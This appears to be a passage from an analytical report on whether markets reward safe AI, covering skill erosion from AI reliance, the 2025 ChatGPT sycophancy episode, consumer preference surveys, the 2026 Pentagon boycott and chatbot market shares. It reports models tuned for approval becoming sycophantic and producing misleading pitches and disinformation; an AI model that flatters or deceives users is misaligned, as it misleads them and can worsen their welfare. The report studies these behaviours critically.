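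The harm thus depends on how people use an assistant, and a user who knew this could avoid it without changing products. It is much less certain that users do know. Aouad and colleagues point to studies in education where a false sense of mastery may have left students with gaps in their knowledge. A test taken without AI reveals such gaps, but a programmer who always has her assistant open may never take one.

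Their model shows how this can continue for years. A worker's effort, skill and AI assistance add up to the total input to a task. In a simple version with invented numbers, she finds it worthwhile to add effort until the total reaches 10. With a skill of 4 and no AI, she supplies 6 units of effort. If AI supplies 3, she supplies only 3 and produces as much as before, so she cannot detect the problem from her output. But effort builds skill, so she now learns more slowly. Workers whose skill and AI assistance together exceed 10 produce more than she does without any effort. If heavier assistance leaves too few such experts, average output falls in the long run, even though AI never makes anyone less productive at a given level of skill. Most of the model's results hold even when workers look ahead, so lower output does not prove that they chose badly, because they may value the effort they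 save.

Users may also notice the loss of skill too late for switching to be attractive. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models skill as something that practice restores and reliance on AI erodes, so leaving AI becomes harder the longer someone uses it. In one case, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1, the value of an expert's independent work. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to independent work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. A period of low prices could therefore lock people in. The model is theoretical, but it has some support from medicine, where researchers have reported that experienced endoscopists lost skill after routinely using AI.

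Suppose an expert programmer starts using AI while it is cheap, and her skill halves in two years, from 1 to 0.5. The price then rises until AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 to her. With her old skill, she would earn more without AI, but at 0.5 she is better off continuing to use it. If skill returns as quickly as it fades, she needs nearly eight months of practice, while earning less, to get back to 0.6. Because she would lose income immediately and gain only later, a present-biased programmer may keep putting off the practice, much as gym members put off cancelling.

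## What happened when AI models were tuned to win approval

Companies see which answers people rate highly and whether people come back the next day, and they can use both to tune their models. They see little of what their users learn over months or years. Researchers have simulated this kind of tuning, and in 2025 it went wrong in a real product, OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Training on simulated customers

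In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, each model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 shoppers with different life stories, who each commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou trained each model to write more like the pitch most shoppers picked and to repeat the reasoning that had led to it. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the shoppers' comments.

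After training on 1,024 products, the model competed against its original version on 1,024 new ones. Two other tasks worked the same way, one with political candidates and simulated voters, the other with news stories and simulated social media users. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims and other problems.

Training a model on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred increased its sales by 6.3 percent and misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. When the training also included the shoppers' comments, sales rose by 5.9 percent and misrepresentation by 14.0 percent. The best-known summary of these results combines the two versions, pairing the 6.3 percent increase in sales with the 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing. No actual purchases were made, and a 6.3 percent increase in sales means that the simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the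 time instead of half the time.

The table gives the results of training that included the audience's comments.

| Task | Model | How often the audience preferred the trained version | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
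| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 14.0 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That is within the noise, because when GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, the share it flagged as misleading ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 percent. The strongest result is on social media, where Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. But on the same task, Llama became more popular even though its disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

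El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. Disinformation in the election task did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

It is also unclear whether the false claims won people over. When Qwen was trained only on winning sales pitches, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but shoppers liked the new pitches no better than the old ones. Training a model on approval may make it less honest even if its audience does not reward dishonesty.

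In one test, the simulated shoppers' tastes carried over to real people. Participants compared descriptions by the original Llama and the trained one, and in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. However, they never received the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description it had read didn't mention the material. A real customer could check the case when it arrived, and return it or write a bad review if the claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts in ways their simulated audience could not.

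### How approval shapes ChatGPT

Real users influenced ChatGPT in two ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers are made more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

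A small change in these weights can change which answer wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's main signal gives a candid answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 8. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 5.8. The flattering answer wins whenever users' ratings make up more than a third of the total.

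Users also influence which version of an assistant a company releases, even if they don't switch to a rival. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If users who get a more flattering version come back more often, a company has a reason to release it to everyone.

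An A/B test can only choose among versions that engineers have built, so a single test gives users limited influence. But their influence can build up over repeated updates, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in the year after its launch in May 2024.

### The update of April 2025

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

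The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

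The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy to weigh against the good user data, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because users had responded well.

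The release reached all users on Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

#### Why the test missed the complaints

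A version can do best in an A/B test even if many people hate it. Suppose half of all users normally return the next day. A new version puts off 5 percent of users so badly that only 30 percent of them return, while 52 percent of the others do. The overall return rate rises from 50 to 50.9 percent, so the new version wins. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the 5 percent who were put off would be 25 million people.

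The public release may also have made the flattery easier to notice. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, and one compliment can seem deserved. After the release, people posted ChatGPT's replies online and could see that it was calling other users geniuses too. Users on X and Reddit then began baiting it into ridiculous answers, as the Wall Street Journal described in an article republished by To Vima in 2026. These attempts were in effect a public test of advice that each user would have found hard to judge alone.

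OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder chatbots partly supports this explanation. The warmer versions lost most of their advantage in engagement within a month, so a short A/B test would have measured that advantage near its peak.

#### The flattery that stayed

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", but Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

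Users had forced OpenAI to withdraw obvious flattery within days. They did not force a second withdrawal over GG's milder flattery, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that it had learned from millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and that OpenAI credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

Those jumps do not show how much users valued the flattery itself, because GPT-4o also became more capable. A user who came back for help with coding got the flattery too. A return rate measures the appeal of the whole model, so a flattering model can succeed even if its users would have preferred it without the flattery.

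The harm also differed from the complaints. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of them had been returning every day for hours, which would count as success if measured by return rate. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### A less flattering model and its critics

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In OpenAI's targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common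 Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. In response to the backlash, OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These users knew both models, so their preference is better evidence of demand than a rating after one conversation. But the models differed in both warmth and flattery, so we can't tell from the backlash which of the two people missed. Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice, since making the model friendlier in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also made it more sycophantic.

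In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

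*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in early December and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. OpenAI's internal dashboards showed that this approach had significantly increased engagement. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

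These memos are evidence of commercial pressure, though not only of pressure to flatter users. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Google had just released a strong new model, and that the December memo also listed better speed and reliability among its goals. OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to work on the product. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, described "code red" alerts as a way to focus staff on one goal.

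### ChatGPT and its rivals in 2026

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that feedback from the model's fans had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which included controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The figure of 0.1 percent understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o's retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested partly because they found the newer model cold.

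OpenAI went ahead anyway. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. By then, lawsuits over users' suicides and breakdowns were also putting pressure on the company, in addition to its customers' wishes.

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider the current ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but a reporter who tried five ways of getting it to flatter him had a different impression. Five attempts by one person are weak evidence, though they are consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that models have not become steadily more flattering since 2024.

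Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, but its model Claude also sometimes flatters users. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users can rarely check the advice they get on these two subjects.

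Competition between AI companies has shifted partly to products whose results are easier to check, such as coding tools. Flattery probably matters less there, because programmers soon notice code that does not run. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and Anthropic's coding tool had become a favourite of developers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Altman admitted that OpenAI had made missteps in product direction and research.

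### OpenAI's defence and the missing data

OpenAI denies that it designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and that ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It argues that people who are genuinely helped will subscribe "for the long haul", which would make safety and profit compatible.

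OpenAI's conduct gives this defence some support. The company withdrew HH despite good test results, replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and later retired GPT-4o even though its fans objected. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

But HH had done especially well on how likely people were to return daily, so tracking returns instead of hours can still reward flattery. The company has promised to weigh long-term satisfaction, but that addresses the problem only if it asks people later how the advice turned out.

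Users' long-term outcomes are hard to build into training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ratings arrive immediately and in huge numbers, while regret or progress toward a goal shows up later, if the company observes it at all. They propose that companies offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being, which people could choose and overrule. They argue that users complained first about flattery and then about coldness because assistants have a single default manner, that of a compliant concierge, when people sometimes want a coach.

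Without OpenAI's retention data, outsiders cannot tell how large HH's advantage was or whether it would have lasted. They also cannot tell whether the people who complained about HH stopped using ChatGPT, whether OpenAI lost more users to GPT-5's coldness or to Google's new model, or how much warmth contributed to any growth after the Code Orange. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so even OpenAI may not know how users would have behaved after six months with it.

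A longer A/B test could answer part of this. OpenAI could give randomly chosen users a less flattering version for six months, keep everything else the same, and then compare how many people in each group still used ChatGPT or paid for it. If the less flattering version caught up, the company would have a commercial reason to prefer it and to stop relying on short tests. If it didn't, OpenAI would know how many users it would lose by being more candid, but it would still have to ask those users whether they were better off.

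## What consumers say they want from AI and when they have switched

OpenAI keeps its retention data private, but outsiders can ask people what they want from an AI assistant and use app downloads and web traffic to estimate which assistants people use. Economists call these two kinds of evidence stated and revealed preference.

People usually give up nothing by stating a preference. Someone who tells a pollster that companies should develop AI more slowly and more safely is answering as a citizen rather than as a customer. The woman who needed a lawyer could sensibly vote to ban dangerous AI lawyers and still hire one. A question that asks people to give something up for safety, even hypothetically, is a better guide to what they would buy.

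### Choosing between imaginary chatbots

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several features, usually including price. Researchers infer from these choices what each feature is worth to people, instead of asking them directly.

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, by Wang, Min and colleagues, reports a choice experiment with 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, in the winter of 2022 to 2023. Each woman saw seven pairs of health chatbots and chose one or neither from each pair. The chatbots cost 0 to 20 yuan a month and answered correctly 60 to 100 percent of the time. They also differed in how practical and easy to understand their answers were, which topics they covered, and whether they collected background information.

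The usual statistical model gives each chatbot a score that adds up the value of its features. If d is chatbot A's score minus chatbot B's, the probability that a woman who picks one of the two picks A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

In the Hebei data, raising a chatbot's accuracy from 60 to 100 percent added 0.940 to its score, and each yuan of monthly price subtracted 0.095. The ratio of these numbers implies that the average participant would pay up to 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) more a month for perfect accuracy. If the fully accurate chatbot cost 5 yuan a month and the 60 percent one was free, about 61 percent of women would choose the fully accurate one. That share would fall to about half at 10 yuan and 28 percent at 20 yuan.

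Smaller improvements in accuracy were worth much less. Women valued a chatbot with 70 percent accuracy at 5.9 yuan a month more than one with 60 percent accuracy, and one with 90 percent accuracy at 6.7 yuan more. Raising accuracy from 70 to 90 percent would therefore have earned a seller less than one extra yuan a month, though these estimates are imprecise. Whether the chatbot collected background information had no significant effect on the women's choices.

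The experiment also gave the women a reliable accuracy figure for each chatbot, which real users lack. It shows what people might pay for accuracy when they know how accurate each chatbot is, but someone asking an assistant about a quarrel can't tell how accurate its answer is.

### What people would pay for privacy

Americans who use AI seem to value privacy. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Jennifer Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 of them in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of US users. Six times, each person chose one of two subscription plans or neither. The choices implied that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep the company from training models on what they wrote. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay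 $15.24 to avoid human review. Still, people named price as their main reason in 38 percent of choices, more often than any privacy feature.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of concerns. In the study, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between AI systems for medicine, finance and education that differed on 11 ethical principles. Overall, they cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. Non-maleficence, which covers safety and the prevention of harm, was not in the top three. Sustainability and solidarity, which mostly benefit other people, mattered least.

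The largest group, 47 percent of participants, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and cite them as a reason for regulation. Some may care about harm but expect someone else to prevent it, as airline passengers do when they choose a flight by price.

None of the three experiments measured what people would pay for an assistant that flatters less or preserves its user's skills, so the $11.20 for privacy is weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid the long-term harms that mainly concern this report.

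### Why people pay less than they say

People in choice experiments can overstate what they would pay for a feature, which economists call hypothetical bias. They are spending imaginary money, and they may want to look responsible. The experiment also draws attention to features that a real sign-up page might mention only in its terms of service.

Zou's calculation leaves out the times people chose neither plan, so the amounts apply to people who would take some plan anyway. Zou cautions that the amounts measure how much people value one feature relative to another and are not market prices.

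In the same survey, more than 80 percent of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Of five protective tools, such as temporary chats, those who knew used 0.34 more on average than those who did not. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

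Zou concludes that people are concerned but lack information. That may be right, but people determined to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone else about it might change their behaviour much less than we would expect from the 0.34. Zou also cites an experiment by Athey and colleagues in which small incentives and inconveniences affected people's privacy choices more than their stated preferences did.

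People may not admit to a researcher that they want a product they find embarrassing, such as an AI girlfriend. If so, surveys overstate the demand for caution and also understate the demand for some of the products that worry people most.

#### Wary users who stay

Many people who distrust chatbots use them regularly. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 123 American users into three groups by how risky, trustworthy and fair they thought chatbots were. In the most distrustful group, 41 percent used chatbots more than once a week, though this figure is approximate because the sample was small.

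These people may be acting consistently with their beliefs. Someone who thinks an assistant is often wrong can check its answers and still save time. And if all assistants seem equally risky, switching would not seem safer. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked only about faults that users can observe in a chatbot's answers, such as false claims and insults. They left out more indirect harms, so the survey cannot show whether fear of long-run harm makes people leave.

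Even a preference for one company over another often does not determine which assistant people use. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 percent put Claude higher. Yet across all users, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent and Claude for only 7 percent. Among Claude's users, 76 percent put it in their top three for trust, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust Anthropic may be the ones who try it. If using it builds trust, a trustworthy company's difficulty is getting people to try its product.

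### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, a political dispute gave millions of people a reason to try Claude. The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei refused because Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

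Consumers reacted quickly, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775 percent. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days. Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that Saturday, and on Monday more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

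The 295 percent figure is the increase in daily uninstalls, not the share of users who left. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level, which added about eight ordinary days' worth. If, for example, 0.1 percent of users normally delete the app each day, the boycott led an extra 0.8 percent to delete it over those four days. Some of them may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

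Other figures also suggest a small loss. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip. On Monday, its daily users worldwide rose 3 percent. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, which would be about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The count included people who had only pledged to stop using it or had shared news of their boycott.

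Claude's gain was proportionally large because its audience was small to begin with. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience is 60 times the size of Claude's. Some of the new users also paid. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday, and a paid subscription is better evidence of commitment than a free download.

#### How much of the rise came from advertising

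Claude was already rising in Apple's App Store rankings before the dispute. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that made fun of OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd before those advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. By that account, most of the rise came before the Pentagon deal became public.

Lee gives different figures, with Claude ranked 124th in late January and still more than 20 places from the top on February 22. If these are right, the dispute explains much more of Claude's rise. Either way, advertisements that had run weeks earlier don't easily explain the jump in ChatGPT's uninstalls on the day after the deal. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also gained. Its US downloads rose 9 percent while Claude's were surging, compared with a usual daily rise of 2 percent.

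### What the boycott measured

People that weekend were reacting to news about surveillance and weapons. Neither assistant had become safer or more dangerous for its users, and the episode doesn't show that people would leave a product because it flattered them or weakened their skills.

The boycott is better evidence about externalities, and it is more hopeful than the simple theory predicts. Many users left to prevent harm that would fall mostly on others, although a selfish customer would have stayed. It helps explain this that they gave up little by switching. The user of assistant A would have switched to B for strangers' sake only if he weighted their losses at more than 80 percent of his own. If B had given him 9.9 units of benefit, almost as much as A, a weight of 2 percent would have been enough. Claude and ChatGPT were probably about that close for many everyday tasks.

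People also had mixed motives for deleting ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that people pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* adds alleged links to the US immigration agency ICE. Some people may have deleted the app more to protest against Trump than to object to unsafe AI.

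Customers could not easily tell how much safer Anthropic's position was, either. Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded. Until recently, Anthropic had also been the only company of its kind approved for use in classified military systems, according to *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In the same story, Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who now runs a robotics centre, gives Anthropic half the blame for the military's misplaced faith in AI because, she says, it exaggerated what the technology could do.

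But customers could see that Anthropic had given up a contract worth up to $200 million. A visible sacrifice can persuade people who cannot check a company's promises, much as Klein and Leffler argued that spending on a brand name can. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes furthest, suggesting that the surge shows Anthropic's mission and its market to be better aligned than critics had assumed. That is reasonable for a dramatic public refusal, but most safety work happens out of sight. A company that spends six months making its model less flattering has no such moment to show its customers.

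The reaction put pressure on OpenAI. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that the company should not have rushed it. Even a boycott by a small share of users can affect a company that worries about its reputation.

### Market shares since the boycott

Three months later, ChatGPT's market share was at a record low. Sensor Tower estimated that at the end of May ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

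ChatGPT had lost share even though its monthly users had grown by 62 percent in a year, while Claude's had grown by 640 percent. Web traffic estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb show that ChatGPT's share started falling long before the Pentagon deal. The Decoder published the estimates for December 2025, AIGazine published those for February, and The Decoder published those for spring in *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*.

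| Share of web visits to AI chatbots | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 68% | 18.2% | About 2% |
| February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | Just over 3% |
| Spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | Nearly 8% |

PPC Land reports that ChatGPT's share was 52.7 percent by May 26. It had therefore lost roughly three percentage points a month both before and after the boycott. The decline did not speed up, as it should have if the boycott had driven many people away for good.

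The biggest gains shifted from Gemini to Claude. Between December and February, Gemini gained about six points and Claude about one. From February to spring, Gemini gained only about two and Claude nearly five. The boycott could have caused this shift if people who were already leaving ChatGPT chose Claude instead of Gemini because of it, but Claude also had other attractions at the time.

#### Other reasons to switch

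The Decoder attributes Gemini's surge in late 2025 to the new Gemini 3 model and especially to its image generator. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that visits to Gemini's website doubled between August and November 2025, while visits to ChatGPT's rose by about 1 percent. Google also built Gemini into Gmail and Docs, which Similarweb thinks is its main advantage. People who start using an assistant because it is already in their email have not compared its safety with that of other assistants.

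The obvious alternative explanation for switching to Claude is that people wanted it for work. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks, almost five times its share of users overall. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) describes Claude as a convenient tool for work and adds that ChatGPT's advertisements annoyed users. Pearl also mentions the advertisements, as well as OpenAI's turn toward business customers and its decision to close the video app Sora.

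No published figures separate these causes. To separate them, researchers would need to follow the same people from before the dispute until months afterwards, and compare those who heard about it with similar people who did not. The Pew Research Center survey *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* provides a good baseline because it ended on February 23, days before the deal, but a single survey cannot show who switched later or why. In it, 44 percent of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 6 percent said they used Claude.

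#### The latest figures

Claude has kept growing. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude had 11.7 percent of web visits to chatbots worldwide and 14.8 percent in the United States, close behind Gemini's 16.5 percent there. So Claude's use at least did not fall back to its earlier level after new users arrived in March.

ChatGPT also recovered from the boycott within months. Its weekly users rose from 900 million in late February to about 1.2 billion in the autumn, and it gained hundreds of millions of monthly web visits between May and October.

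ChatGPT's apparent dominance depends on whether analysts count users or sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that no rival has even 10 percent of all web and app sessions. A person who opens ChatGPT six times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but adds about 180 sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. ChatGPT sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then started rising again. They had stalled more than half a year before the Pentagon deal, so the deal cannot have stopped their growth.

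### Products with fewer restrictions

Some less cautious AI products have grown quickly, which suggests that users are not generally moving toward safer AI. Elon Musk's company xAI has promoted its assistant Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that Grok's share of the app market had reached a record 15.2 percent, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. Meta AI, which has no special reputation for safety, grew faster than Claude. According to Salience, US app users grew 435 percent for Meta AI, 349 percent for Claude and 117 percent for Grok between June 2025 and May 2026.

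These cases are no easier to interpret than Claude's. Meta can promote its assistant to everyone who uses its social networks, and Grok is available inside X. Grok's growth has since largely stalled, and its share of web visits stayed near 3 percent throughout. Sensor Tower put its share below 5 percent in May, but that may reflect a different counting method rather than a collapse since February. Nobody has shown how many people chose Grok because it refuses fewer requests, or left because of the requests it carried out.

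Executives seem to expect looser rules to attract customers. *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, by the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would relax some restrictions for adults, allowing erotic content and more friend-like behaviour. The consultancy argues that companies would do better to sell safety as an advantage. Executives might doubt that, since the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o wanted a more flattering model back.

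### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who accused it of putting its own interests before safety. These events concerned long-run harm much more directly than the Pentagon deal did, so a visible reaction from customers would have been valuable evidence.

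No one can tell from the published figures whether the dismissals affected usage. ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion sessions in September, but that was before the dismissals and continued a rise that had begun in July. Claude's high share in October came after months of growth. An effect of 1 or 2 percent in either direction would not be visible in monthly totals for a market growing this fast.

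The absence of a visible boycott is also only weak evidence that people did not care. In February, one company refused a deal that another accepted within hours, so angry users knew which app to delete and which to install. In the autumn, critics were accusing both companies of recklessness, and users who believed them had no obvious safer assistant to choose.

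## How disclosure, liability, business buyers and self-control tools change the incentive

Four changes to the market could make safety more profitable, and they address different problems. In the autumn of 2026, someone who had lost faith in the big AI companies had no easy way to find out which assistant was safest, and a trusted rating might have helped. But a rating would do little for a user who already knows that an assistant will harm him later and picks it anyway.

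| Change | Users discount later harm | Users cannot see the harm | Strangers bear the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety ratings | No help | Helps | Helps if buyers care about strangers |
| Liability | Helps if users can sue | Helps if someone can prove the harm | Helps if strangers can sue |
| Business buyers and insurers | Help in part | Help | Help if they would have to pay |
| Self-control tools | Help if users accept them | No help | No help |

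### Ratings and labels

Economists have learned most about safety labels from restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced window cards that show diners a restaurant's hygiene inspection grade as a letter. Diners rarely see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill often can't tell which meal caused it. Before the cards, only about a quarter of the county's restaurants were clean enough to earn an A.

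Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene cards appeared, and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also found that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, and that this was not only because diners had moved to cleaner restaurants. If so, restaurants must have improved their hygiene, which would also have protected diners who never looked at the cards.

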